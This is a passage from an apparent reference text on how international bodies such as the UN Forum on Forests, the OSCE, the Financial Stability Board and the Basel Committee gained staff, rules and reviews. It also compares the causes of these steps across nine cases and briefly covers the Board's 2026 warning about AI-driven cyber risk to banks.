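Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, argues that the talks continued because governments feel obliged to deal with environmental problems together, even when they do not want a common policy. Walking out would look irresponsible, so they create hollow institutions. Some of these are "decoys", meant to prevent real rules. In an interview on the Ecopolitics Podcast, Dimitrov explained that governments can answer demands for action by pointing to the body they have already set up.

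An empty institution may also result from an honest attempt that failed. If governments designed the Forum to be empty, their internal papers should show officials supporting it because it would block a treaty. They should also have removed powers from its mandate at the start, resisted even cheap improvements later, and cited its existence when they rejected stronger proposals. If the Forum was an honest attempt, the records should show governments trying to strengthen it and losing the vote or the funding.

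The public record fits both accounts of the Forum, which may have been a decoy for some of its founders and a failed first step towards a treaty for others. Under its founding resolution of 2000, members were to consider within five years whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework on forests. Canada and other supporters of a treaty could see the Forum as a step towards one, while opponents could see it as a way to postpone the decision. In 2005 members agreed only to negotiate a voluntary code or understanding later.

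The recent budget cuts could reflect either neglect or governments' use of the Forum as cover. Donors told reporters privately in 2026 that forests were a low priority, which suggests neglect. But governments using the Forum as cover could also accept the cuts, because they need it only to exist. If the Forum was meant to prevent all stronger rules, it failed, because companies, donors and the EU acted outside it.

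### Labels, payments and trade laws

Private certification came first, in 1993, when environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The council sets standards for managing forests, and owners who pass an independent audit can sell wood with its label. Inspection and the threat of losing the label are stronger than anything the UN Forum has. But certification is voluntary, and owners whose customers don't ask for it can ignore it. It is also most common in Europe and North America rather than in the tropics. Most deforestation clears land for farming, and a label on wood does little to prevent that.

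Payments for avoided deforestation developed mainly under the climate convention, after Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed them in 2005. Suppose a country expects to lose 100,000 hectares of forest a year but loses only 80,000. A donor pays for the carbon kept in the other 20,000. If officials set the expected loss too high, the donor pays for forest that nobody was going to clear. Loggers may also move to a neighbouring country that has no such deal.

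Brazil launched a different scheme, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, at the UN climate conference in November 2025. The fund is meant to invest its capital and use the returns to pay tropical countries for the forest they keep, so nobody has to predict how much they would have cleared. It had $6.7 billion in pledges by May 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, but its planners want $125 billion, most of it from private investors.

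The strongest legal duties come from the EU's deforestation regulation of 2023. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. A Dutch company that imports Indonesian palm oil, for example, must obtain the coordinates of every plot where the palms grew. It must also verify that nobody cleared forest there after 31 December 2020 and that the growers obeyed Indonesian law. It then files a statement in an EU database and gives customs the reference number. If any plot was still forest in 2021, the company cannot legally sell the oil in the EU.

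The EU has twice postponed the law, which was originally due to apply from the end of 2024. The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year* attributes the delays to problems with the database and to objections from trading partners and industry. The EU also made the rules lighter. The European Commission expects all the changes since 2023 to cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Key products excluded as EU rewrites deforestation law ahead of 2026 rollout*.

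As of early December 2026, the law was due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027. Not every country was ready to enforce it. Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that Ireland's penalties, including fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of EU turnover, were still in a draft bill.

The obligations also depend on how the EU rates each country's risk. According to HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026*, about 140 countries are rated low-risk, including the EU's own members, the United States and China. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are in the stricter "standard" category. Developing countries feared this kind of trade condition in 1991, but the EU imposed it without using the Forest Principles. Exporting countries have no vote on the conditions but can challenge the law at the WTO. In May 2026, the Forum's members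 argued over whether to say that measures against deforestation must follow WTO rules.

Access to a large market gives exporters a strong reason to comply, but only for goods they want to sell there. A palm-oil company could send oil from older plantations to Europe and oil from newly cleared land to other buyers. Europe's imports would then be linked to less deforestation, while total deforestation would hardly change. Because the law had not yet taken effect in early December 2026, there was no evidence of how often this would happen.

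### The investment treaty that failed in 1998

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment took almost the opposite path from the forest talks. Its negotiators aimed for strong obligation, delegation and consequences all at once. In May 1995 ministers of the OECD countries began negotiating a binding treaty with precise rules on how governments treat foreign investors. The treaty would have let companies bring claims against governments before international tribunals.

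The negotiators had planned to finish within two years. In 1997 campaigners obtained a draft and published it on the internet, where labour and environmental groups used it to organise opposition. These groups warned that companies could challenge new health or environmental laws. Governments also disagreed. France and Canada wanted to protect their cultural industries, and Europeans objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks ended that December.

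The OECD completed its bribery convention during the same years with largely the same members, so the lack of a capable secretariat cannot explain the investment treaty's failure. The bribery negotiators started from an existing recommendation and offered exporters a clear benefit, because the ban also covered their competitors. The investment treaty offered less, because OECD countries were already fairly open to one another's companies and the developing countries where investors most wanted protection were not members. Governments continued to sign bilateral investment treaties, often with the same kind of tribunals.

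### The OSCE's missing charter

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) shows how much a body can gain without a founding treaty. It began as a series of conferences that produced the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975. After the Cold War, governments wanted help with elections, minority rights and new conflicts. In 1990 they agreed to set up a small secretariat and offices for elections and conflict prevention. From 1995 they called the conference an organisation, but stated that this did not change its legal status. Like GATT after the Organization for Trade Cooperation failed, it grew through decisions that no parliament had to ratify.

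The OSCE now has 57 member states. It observes elections, publishes its findings and has sent long-term missions to many countries. From 2014 its civilian monitors in Ukraine reported almost daily on the fighting in the east. The forest talks never matched these gains in staff and review, although the UN Forum also has a secretariat.

Because the OSCE has no founding treaty, its legal status and the protection of its staff depend largely on each country's laws and on separate agreements. In 2007, experts drafted a convention to fix this. Russia also wanted a founding charter, which the United States opposed, and governments adopted neither.

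A charter would not necessarily remove the organisation's more serious weakness, its need for consensus on its main decisions. Russia refused to extend the Ukraine mission in March 2022, a month after its full-scale invasion, and the mission had to close. Members also failed to agree on a regular budget for 2022, 2023 or 2024, so the organisation had to rely on temporary spending arrangements.

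## 1999–2026: The Financial Stability Board and stricter Basel reviews

The Financial Stability Board, like the OSCE, gained staff and new tasks without a founding treaty. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators to look for dangers to the global financial system and coordinate their response. It began in 1999 as the Financial Stability Forum, and governments strengthened it after the 2008 crisis. The same crisis led the Basel Committee to write stricter bank rules and start grading its members on whether they had adopted them.

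### A forum after the Asian crisis

In July 1997 Thailand gave up defending its currency, and foreign lenders soon pulled out of Indonesia, South Korea and other Asian economies too. The next year Russia defaulted on part of its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, nearly failed. No international body was watching the whole financial system. Separate groups of supervisors dealt with banks, securities and insurance, while the IMF dealt mainly with governments.

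The G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, how international financial bodies could work together better. In February 1999 he advised against a large new institution and proposed regular meetings of the officials already in charge. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum the same month. According to the Financial Stability Board (2009), they wanted better exchange of information and closer cooperation in supervising financial markets.

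The Forum's members could compare what they saw, point out gaps in regulation and recommend changes. They also chose twelve existing sets of standards for countries to adopt first, including the Basel Committee's principles for bank supervision. But the Forum could not make anyone adopt them, and it did not inspect its members. In 2000 it sorted 42 offshore financial centres into three groups by the quality of their supervision. It left the detailed assessments to the IMF and dropped the list five years later.

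The Forum started with the G7 countries and later added Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, where the crisis had done much of its damage, were not members.

### From Forum to Board

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and lending between banks almost stopped. Two months later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, held their first summit and asked the Financial Stability Forum to admit more emerging economies. At their London summit in April 2009 they relaunched it as the Financial Stability Board.

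The Financial Stability Board (2009) announced that the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission could join, which doubled the number of member countries and territories from 12 to 24. It also gained a full-time secretary general and a larger secretariat. Its new tasks included reviewing the work of bodies such as the Basel Committee, running early-warning exercises with the IMF and preparing for the failure of large international firms.

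Membership now came with duties. The G20 leaders endorsed a charter for the Board in September 2009 and a revised one in June 2012. The revised charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) commits members to "implement international financial standards" and to "undergo periodic peer reviews". It also commits them to let the Board monitor whether they carry out agreed reforms, a duty that was not on the April 2009 list. The Board reports periodically on how well members keep these commitments.

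Article 23 of the same charter reads: "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." The 2009 charter contained the same disclaimer. A member that refuses a review therefore breaks a public promise but does not break the law.

Members also kept close control of the Board. Under the April 2009 plan, the Board was to "manage" planning for cross-border crises, and its chair would choose the steering committee that guides work between full meetings. By 2012 the Board was to "support" such planning, and the members as a whole chose the committee.

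In January 2013 the Board registered as an association under Swiss law, a form that many clubs and charities use. This let it hold money and sign contracts in its own name. Registration did not require a treaty and gave the Board no new power over governments.

| Feature | Forum in 2008 | Board in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member countries and territories | 12 | 24, plus EU institutions |
| Members' duties | Taking part in discussions | Adopting standards, undergoing reviews and accepting monitoring |
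| Legal obligation | None | None |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Staff | A handful | A few dozen |
| Funding | The BIS | Mainly the BIS |
| Contact with non-members | Occasional regional meetings | Six regional groups, with about 70 other jurisdictions |

The Board still has a small staff for the work it has taken on, while the IMF employs about 3,000 people. The BIS still houses the secretariat, although the 2012 charter required a committee to look for other sources of money.

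### Basel III

The Basel Committee grew from 13 to 27 countries and territories in 2009. In December 2010 it published Basel III, which corrected several faults in the earlier bank-capital rules.

Most of the changes concerned the quality of capital. Under the older rules, a bank could support a $100 million company loan with as little as $2 million of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The rest of the required $8 million could be weaker forms of capital. Basel III raised the common equity minimum to $4.5 million and added a buffer of $2.5 million. A bank that uses part of the buffer can stay open but must limit payments such as dividends. Supervisors can enlarge the buffer when lending grows dangerously fast.

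Basel III also added a leverage ratio, which ignores how risky an asset is supposed to be. A bank needs tier 1 capital worth at least 3 per cent of its total exposures. Under Basel II it could hold $1 billion of top-rated mortgage securities with $16 million of capital, but the leverage ratio requires $30 million. Another new rule requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

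As with the earlier rules, each member still had to put Basel III into its own law.

### How the Basel Committee grades its members

In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme to check whether members did so. The Basel Committee's *RCAP* describes reviews of three things: whether members adopt the rules on time, whether national rules match the agreed ones, and whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios consistently. Only the second kind leads to a grade for a country. The Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the process, which takes about a year:

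1. The country compares its own rules with the Basel standards.
2. The Committee's secretary general chooses a team leader, usually a senior official from another member. The secretariat then picks experts who are independent of the country under review.
3. Two experts check each part of the rules. The team uses data from a sample of banks to estimate how much each departure changes their capital ratios.
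4. The country comments on the draft and can correct its rules before a cut-off date.
5. A separate team checks the report, and the Committee approves and publishes it.

The Committee tries to approve each report by consensus. If it cannot, it records the minority's views in a footnote. A government that disagrees with its grade can record its objection but should not be able to suppress the grade, much as in the OECD's bribery reviews.

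| Grade | Effect of the departures on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the rules |

A country that falls short of the standard in one area gets no credit for being stricter than the standard in others. As a guideline, its overall grade should be no more than one step above its lowest component grade.

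After giving a member a poor grade, the Committee lists the problems and normally returns to them in the next review. It cannot fine the member or change national law. Pressure to fix the problems comes from the other supervisors on the Committee and from investors, who can see that a bank's reported ratio may overstate its strength.

The grades also cover only the written rules, not whether supervisors enforce them or whether banks are safe. Reviewers graded Switzerland compliant in 2013. Ten years later its second-largest bank, Credit Suisse, lost its customers' confidence and had to be sold to a rival, although it was still reporting capital well above the minimum.

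### The EU's poor grade in 2014

The EU's version of Basel III took effect in January 2014 and applied to about 8,000 banks. A Canadian official led the Basel Committee's review of it, with six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They examined the rules in the nine EU countries that belonged to the Committee and tested their effects on 20 large banks.

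The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) graded 14 components. Eight were compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the second lowest. These were some of the main departures:

| EU rule | Basel III rule | Grade of the component |
|---|---|---|
| No capital against one kind of loss on many derivatives | Capital against that loss | Non-compliant |
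| Permanent use of the standard zero weight for many government bonds, even by banks that model their other risks | Permanent exceptions only for minor parts of the business | Materially non-compliant |
| Lighter treatment of banks' stakes in insurers | Deduct the stakes from capital, or use a method at least as strict | Largely compliant |

The derivatives rule concerned losses that occur before anyone defaults. If an airline owes a bank money under a fuel-price contract and the airline's finances weaken, the contract is worth less to the bank, even if the airline has made every payment. Basel III required banks to hold capital against these losses, but the EU exempted contracts with many companies and public bodies.

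The EU also lowered the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by multiplying it by 0.7619. Loans that would have required €8 million of capital needed only about €6.1 million. The multiplier is 8 divided by 10.5. Basel III's new buffer had raised the total requirement from 8 to 10.5 per cent, and the multiplier cancelled that increase for these loans.

Some of the findings were open to dispute. The European Commission drafted its rule on insurers in June 2011, but the Basel Committee did not publish the stricter condition until that December, in a list of answers to frequently asked questions. The reviewers accepted that the Commission had acted in good faith but still counted the difference against the EU. Under the 2025 handbook, reviewers can no longer base a finding on such an answer alone.

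The EU and the reviewers also disagreed about mortgages. If a family borrowed €90,000 against a €100,000 house, the EU gave the first €80,000 a low risk weight and treated the rest as unsecured. The reviewers thought a bank should use the low weight only if the house was worth substantially more than the whole loan.

The EU authorities praised the reviewers' work and pointed out that all the banks in the sample had enough capital even after correcting for the differences. But they would not propose a new derivatives law while the Committee was revising its own rule. The leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were more critical, calling the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency" in a statement quoted in Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014).

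Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, replied that G20 leaders, including Europe's, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III. It warned that the EU would lose influence over future standards if it did not apply the existing ones. But the EU later extended the discount for small businesses and kept its derivatives exemptions.

The reviews had some effect. The EU corrected several smaller problems while the review team was still at work. The Basel Committee reported in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014) that many members had changed their rules after a review. The grades seem to have worked best on faults that no powerful group wanted to defend.

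### Why governments depart from rules they helped to write

On the same day, a team made up mostly of Europeans graded the United States "largely compliant", although the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded* rated two of the 13 components materially non-compliant. Bruegel traces both to an American law that stops bank regulators from relying on credit rating agencies. The other seven members reviewed by then, including China and Brazil, were all compliant, so the two powers with the most influence over the rules had the two lowest grades.

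Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance*, attributes this to who takes part at each stage. Regulators negotiate the standards with little involvement from elected politicians, and large international banks have the money and contacts to influence the outcome. Smaller banks and their customers have more influence when each country turns the standards into domestic rules, because politicians need their support. They can then win changes they failed to get in Basel.

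American regulators had led the Basel II talks, but they planned to apply the new rules to only about a dozen large banks. A 2005 study estimated that these banks' capital requirements would fall by about 15 per cent on average. Some 7,000 smaller banks would have stayed under the old rules and competed at a disadvantage. They complained to Congress, where many members had small banks in their districts. Some officials also worried about financial stability. The regulators delayed the rules until December 2007 and limited how far capital could fall.

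In the EU, Basel II changed different banks' requirements by much smaller amounts, and governments adopted it without much resistance. Basel III, by contrast, met opposition from savings banks, cooperatives and business associations, which warned that the new rules would reduce lending to small firms. The European Parliament and several governments agreed, and the final law contained many of the changes they wanted. A British minister said, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement."

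American community banks also fought Basel III. They collected more than 14,000 signatures, and over fifty senators from both parties wrote to the regulators on their behalf. But the regulators could give small banks relief while keeping strict rules for the largest ones. This barely hurt the American grade because the Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks.

The EU had chosen to apply the same law to every bank, so a concession to a village savings bank also helped Deutsche Bank. That choice probably explains much of the difference between the two grades. Quaglia's account also fits some departures better than others. Small businesses and their banks wanted the lending discount, but governments benefited when banks could buy government bonds without needing more capital. Bruegel stresses this motive and the wish to hide European banks' weakness.

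Quaglia used public documents and interviews with officials and lobbyists to compare two sets of rules in two places. The four cases give good evidence of how the opposition formed, but they cannot show how often such opposition succeeds elsewhere. They also cover only the adoption of rules, not enforcement.

### Is the Board more than a renamed forum?

In 2009 the US treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, called the Board a fourth pillar of global economic cooperation, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO. The political scientist Eric Helleiner has doubted that it deserved the title, because it had little power of its own.

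The best evidence for Geithner's view is the Board's list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The Board has published it every year since 2011, using a method from the Basel Committee. In 2014 it contained 30 banks, 14 in the EU and eight in the United States. Supervisors require the listed banks to hold extra capital, a more costly consequence than any that followed from the Forum's work. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 1 per cent surcharge means another $10 billion of common equity.

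The Board also connects work that used to be separate. The Basel Committee and the groups for securities and insurance report to it, and it can coordinate new standards in areas that none of them covers. It regularly reports to governments on which members have carried out the reforms they promised.

But the Board depends on others for nearly all of this. The G20 gave it its mandate, endorsed its charters and still asks it for particular reports. National authorities, not the Board, impose the extra capital requirements. A country's number of seats depends on the size of its economy and financial markets. Any member can object to a decision.

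The Credit Suisse emergency of March 2023 tested the Board's work on failing banks. After 2008 the Board had agreed standards for closing a large bank without public money, and Switzerland had prepared a plan for Credit Suisse based on them. The Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by UBS, with large state guarantees. The Board could review their decision afterwards but had no say in it.

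The Board is therefore a centre of coordination, but its strength depends largely on the main financial centres. When they broadly agree, it can set a common agenda and make delays visible, though it cannot overrule any of them.

### The unfinished Basel III rules

The Basel Committee completed Basel III in 2017, apart from some later revisions. The last part is a floor that limits how far banks can reduce their required capital by using their own risk models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, as calculated with its models, must be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard method. For example, if a bank's only assets are $1 billion of company loans and its model halves their standard weight of 100 per cent, the floor raises its minimum capital from $40 million to $58 million.

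Members were supposed to start applying these rules in 2022. They postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic, and the largest financial centres then fell further behind:

- **The United States** proposed rules in July 2023 that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 per cent. The banks campaigned against them, and in September 2024 a senior official outlined a version with an increase of about 9 per cent. Regulators had still not issued final rules by November 2025.
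- **The EU** applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027.
- **The United Kingdom** moved its start date to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

Each government feared handicapping its own banks, as in the years before the 1988 capital rule. The American dispute also departs from Quaglia's pattern, because the largest banks rather than the small ones led the domestic opposition.

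The Committee began to review members' final rules in 2025. Under the new handbook, the Committee grades a member non-compliant by default if it has not published all its final rules by a set date, and removes the grade once it has. This makes delay more embarrassing, but a government willing to accept the grade can still wait.

### The Board's warning about frontier AI

In June 2026 the Board's members discussed the risk that powerful new AI models could make cyberattacks on banks much more dangerous. The Financial Stability Board (2026) noted that firms need to repair weaknesses in their software, but rushed repairs could cause new problems. The same month, at the request of the United States as president of the G20, it published draft advice on how financial firms should use AI.

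On 31 August the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). According to a Reuters report by Seers, Bailey thought AI could change the speed, scale and economics of an attack. He also said that many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models.

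Large parts of the financial system rely on the same few technology companies, so an attack that disabled one of them could stop payments at many banks and make customers doubt the others. Bailey therefore asked financial firms to make sure that they and their main suppliers could recover quickly. He also warned that a fall in the market could be worse because investors were borrowing more to buy shares while optimism about AI was helping to keep prices high.

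He also made a request that went beyond finance, urging governments to support the safe release and use of AI models as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bank supervisors can tell a bank to test its defences, but they generally have no authority over the company that develops the model. The Board said only that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Canada has proposed a similar board for AI.

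## What drove the steps

The bodies described so far gained different features at very different speeds. The table below compares nine of them by the number of years from each body's start to its main step. The coding is this reference's own and involves judgement. For example, if the compliance reviews of 2012 counted as the Basel Committee's main step, its entry would be 38 years instead of 14.

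| Body | Starting form | Main step | Years | Preceding crisis | Sponsor | Role of staff and experts | Features that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | Provisional agreement, in force 1948 | WTO, 1995 | 47 | None | United States, EC, Canada | Secretariat shaped the early panels | All six |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Private meetings, 1975 | Stricter export rules, 1992 | 17 | Iraq's secret programme, found after talks had resumed | United States, since the 1970s | No staff of its own | Precise rules |
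| Basel Committee | Committee of supervisors, 1974 | Capital Accord, 1988 | 14 | Debt crisis, 1982 | United States, United Kingdom | National supervisors devised the method | Precise rules, consequences |
| IPCC | Panel under two UN agencies, 1988 | Written review rules, 1993 | 5 | None | None for this step | Scientists wrote the reports | Precise rules, for its own work only |
| OECD bribery group | Ad hoc working group, 1989 | Convention in force, 1999 | 10 | None | United States | Experts worked out a common ban | Obligation, precise rules, review, consequences |
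| Financial Action Task Force | G7 task force, 1989 | List of non-members, 2000 | 11 | None | G7 | Officials evaluated members | Precise rules, review, consequences |
| Forest talks | Talks before the Rio summit, 1990 | Permanent UN Forum, 2000 | 10 | None | United States at first, later Canada and the EU | Secretariat served meetings | Staff |
| OSCE | Conference series, 1975 | Secretariat and offices, 1990 | 15 | End of the Cold War | No single one | No permanent staff before the step | Staff, review |
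| Financial Stability Board | Forum of officials, 1999 | Relaunch as a Board, 2009 | 10 | Financial crisis, 2008 | G20 | A handful of staff before the step | Staff, review, some consequences for banks |

### Crises

The Financial Stability Board is the clearest case of a crisis producing a stronger body, since governments relaunched it within seven months of Lehman Brothers' failure. But five of the nine main steps did not closely follow a sudden crisis. The bribery convention, for instance, came two decades after the scandals that led to the American law.

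In two other cases a crisis helped without deciding the outcome. The debt crisis of 1982 made bank capital urgent, but the Basel talks stayed deadlocked until the United States and Britain acted in 1987. The nuclear suppliers had already started work on dual-use exports when inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme.

Some crises did little to strengthen these bodies. The Asian crisis of 1997–98 led to a forum that could not inspect anyone, and the rescue of Credit Suisse in 2023 gave the Board no say over how a country handles a failing bank. A shock can also weaken or end a body. The end of the Cold War gave the OSCE its first permanent offices but left CoCom without a purpose. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that outside shocks have been a leading immediate reason that formal organisations ended since 1815. The rate at which they ended was highest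 in the 1930s and 1940s, and new, small or loosely organised bodies were the most likely to end.

The Asian crisis and the crisis of 2008 posed much the same problem, and governments had much the same forum for responding to it. The response to the second crisis was stronger, probably partly because it struck the largest American and European banks, so the governments with the most power to change the rules were themselves in trouble. But China, India and Brazil also had much larger economies by 2008, and the G7 could no longer claim to manage world finance alone.

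Financial crises are also so frequent that a step can follow one by coincidence. Major shocks occurred in 1974, 1982, 1991, 1997 and 2008, and the three years after each cover 15 of the 37 years from 1974 to 2011. A step unrelated to any of these shocks would have had about a 40 per cent chance of coming in the three years after one.

### Persuasion, payment and exclusion

A powerful state can persuade others that a rule is in their interest, pay them to accept it, or threaten to leave them out. The third method has the best-developed theory. In *Ruling the world*, Gruber (2000) argues that states sometimes join an institution they dislike because the others can go ahead without them.

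Suppose a small exporting country values the existing trade rules at 10 and joining a new agreement at 7, so it would rather keep the old rules. But two large economies can sign the agreement without it, and being left outside would be worth only 4. The country now has to choose between 7 and 4, so it signs, although it is worse off than before.

The WTO fits this argument well. Developing countries that had stayed out of the optional Tokyo Round codes accepted similar rules once the United States and the EC could withdraw from the old GATT, which is good evidence that many did not join willingly. The Financial Action Task Force put non-members in a similar position by listing them. The Basel Accord fits it less well, because Japan and the other members won real concessions before they agreed.

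With bribery, by contrast, a country can gain by staying out, because its companies may win more contracts when exporters elsewhere stop paying bribes. In the example, staying out would be worth 12 rather than 4, and threatening to go ahead without the country would not persuade it to join. This may be one reason China and India have not joined the convention. The United States relied more on persuasion, which became easier when France and Germany could expect a treaty to bind their main competitors at the same time.

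In the review essay *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions but disputes his explanation for their growing strength and number. The cases give this objection some support, since fear of exclusion cannot explain why the United States accepted the WTO's court.

Payment drove fewer of the steps. The IPCC paid for experts from developing countries to travel to its meetings. Paying for participation in a scientific review is much cheaper than paying for a change in land use. A forest treaty needed large payments more than any other proposal here, but no government offered enough.

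Power also affects whether a body is formal or informal. Roger points out that independent central banks and regulators dominated the early talks on international banking and preferred informality, so power mattered little to the Basel Committee's form. European governments may have wanted something more formal than GATT, but they had to follow the United States once it chose to build on the existing agreement.

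American sponsorship was not enough to create the International Trade Organization or a forest treaty. But none of the nine main steps went ahead against firm American opposition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States took part in all nine bodies from the start or soon after. A comparison that included more bodies founded without the United States might give a different result.

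### International staff

An international body's officials have their own reasons to want it to grow. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) summarises the view of scholars including Michael Barnett, Martha Finnemore and Tana Johnson that international organisations pursue their own goals and often try to expand their staff, budgets and tasks, even against the interests of the states that created them. In this view, if the original task disappears, the staff look for another. Johnson has also studied how the staff of existing organisations help to design new ones.

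If staff caused a step, we would expect them to have proposed it before any powerful government did, or to have got it through despite a powerful government's objection. GATT's panels meet the first condition, since the secretariat seems to have wanted them most, but governments refused to extend them to a more sensitive subject in 1955. Staff could lead as long as the step looked like a small change in procedure.

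The founding of the IPCC is a harder test for Johnson's argument. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, helped start the process by pressing for a climate treaty, but the United States shaped the panel partly to keep him from controlling the issue.

Most of the experts in Basel and in the bribery talks worked for national agencies. They were essential to the drafting, but they answered to their own governments, so their influence does not show that international staff acted independently. The Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote long, precise lists with no staff of its own.

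The WTO's Appellate Body was the most independent group of officials in any of these cases. Its judges had influence over the rules because they were independent, but a government could still refuse to replace them.

Secretariats may also matter less now than they did in GATT's early years. Manulak and Snidal argue in *Supply of informal international governance* that cheaper long-distance communication has been the main driver of informal cooperation between governments and has reduced the relative role of secretariats. They argue that this gives powerful states more control.

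The founding text can give both staff and governments room to act. *Discovering Cooperation* proposes that organisations with open-ended founding agreements can take on new problems as they appear, which creates demand for more delegation. The effect depends partly on how democratic the members are. GATT fits this, since members used its loosely worded Article XXV to create new posts and committees without another treaty. But the UN Forum on Forests also had a broad mandate, and members delegated hardly anything to it.

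### Conditions that helped

Sponsors pushed hardest when companies at home wanted their foreign rivals bound by the same rules. American exporters wanted foreign competitors to stop paying bribes, and American banks objected to stricter capital rules unless foreign banks faced them too. No comparable industry had much to gain from a forest treaty.

Rules also spread more easily when outsiders bore part of the burden. Countries outside the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force could not veto the standards that affected their banks. In the forest talks, the countries that would have given up income from timber and farmland took part and could refuse.

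Rules were easier to apply when a national agency already had power over the people they covered. A bank supervisor can order a bank to raise capital, and an export office can refuse a licence within a week. By contrast, prosecutors need years to prove that a company bribed a foreign minister, and officials in a large tropical forest may have to deal with thousands of farmers and loggers, some of whom are already breaking the law.

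The IPCC and the OSCE met none of these three conditions and still gained written procedures or staff. The conditions therefore seem to matter most for whether anyone faces consequences for ignoring a rule. They are drawn from these nine histories, so the same histories cannot be used to test them independently.

### What larger datasets add

Of the 149 informal bodies Vabulas and Snidal studied, 36 (24 per cent) had gained a treaty, a permanent secretariat or both by 2017, which gives a rough base rate for becoming formal. Of these, 21 had added only a secretariat, four only a treaty and 11 both. Secretariats were about twice as common as treaties, probably because governments can often hire staff without asking a parliament to ratify anything. Another 19 bodies had ended without being replaced.

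The 11 bodies took more than 20 years on average to become fully formal. The typical time was probably much shorter, because the Inter-American System of States took 122 years to become the Organization of American States, and that case alone accounts for about 11 years of the average.

The 24 per cent figure is not a base rate for hardening as a whole, because the dataset misses precise rules, inspections or market pressure that a body gains without a treaty or a secretariat. It also excludes networks of technical officials, such as bank supervisors. E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions* reports 141 of these networks. Many of the informal bodies were young in 2017, so more of them may become formal later. The total is also uncertain, since Roger, using different criteria, counted 179 informal bodies in 2005 alone. No study in this literature gives the share that hardened on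 all six features used here.

Roger's statistical test concerns the form governments choose at the start and covers 90 organisations created by 25 OECD countries between 1950 and 2005. To measure who led the negotiations, he checked whether each delegate came from an independent agency, such as a central bank, and gave more weight to countries with larger economies. He also measured how many domestic actors could block a government's decisions.

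Independent agencies and domestic obstacles both made an informal body more likely. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a variable differs between cases, raised the probability by about 20 percentage points for independent agencies and 13 for domestic obstacles. The probability fell by about 15 points where governments had more opportunity to cheat.

Problems that seemed to need more secrecy were less likely to lead to an informal body, the opposite of what most theories predict. This may be partly because of how Roger measured secrecy. He scored every security or monetary body as needing it and scored others lower if their descriptions contained words such as "science" or "laboratory". He acknowledges that the findings may not apply to developing countries or earlier periods. The findings also cover only how bodies began, not what later changed them. They suggest,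 however, that independent regulators will often resist a treaty, which fits the Basel Committee's record.

Becoming formal does not guarantee survival. Of 561 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. Vabulas and Snidal put the figure for informal bodies at 13 per cent, but these are younger on average and have had less time to fail. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to last, but size may not be the cause, because a useful organisation attracts more members.

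Scholars disagree about how readily governments replace existing institutions. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, stress that these institutions tend to persist, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that states often create a new organisation instead of reforming the old one. Governments did some of both with the WTO, founding a new organisation but keeping GATT's rules, staff and much of its procedure.

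### What nine cases can support

The bribery group hardened without a recent crisis, and the nuclear suppliers wrote precise rules without staff, so neither a crisis nor a staff was always necessary. A powerful sponsor was not always enough, since the forest talks had one and still stalled.

The cases are a poor guide to how often each cause works, because they are all famous, and bodies that achieved something are more likely to become famous. They also overlap. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board share many members and both responded to the 2008 crisis, so they hardly count as two separate tests. The United States took part in all nine cases, so a change in its policy could affect several at once.

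### When a former sponsor turns away

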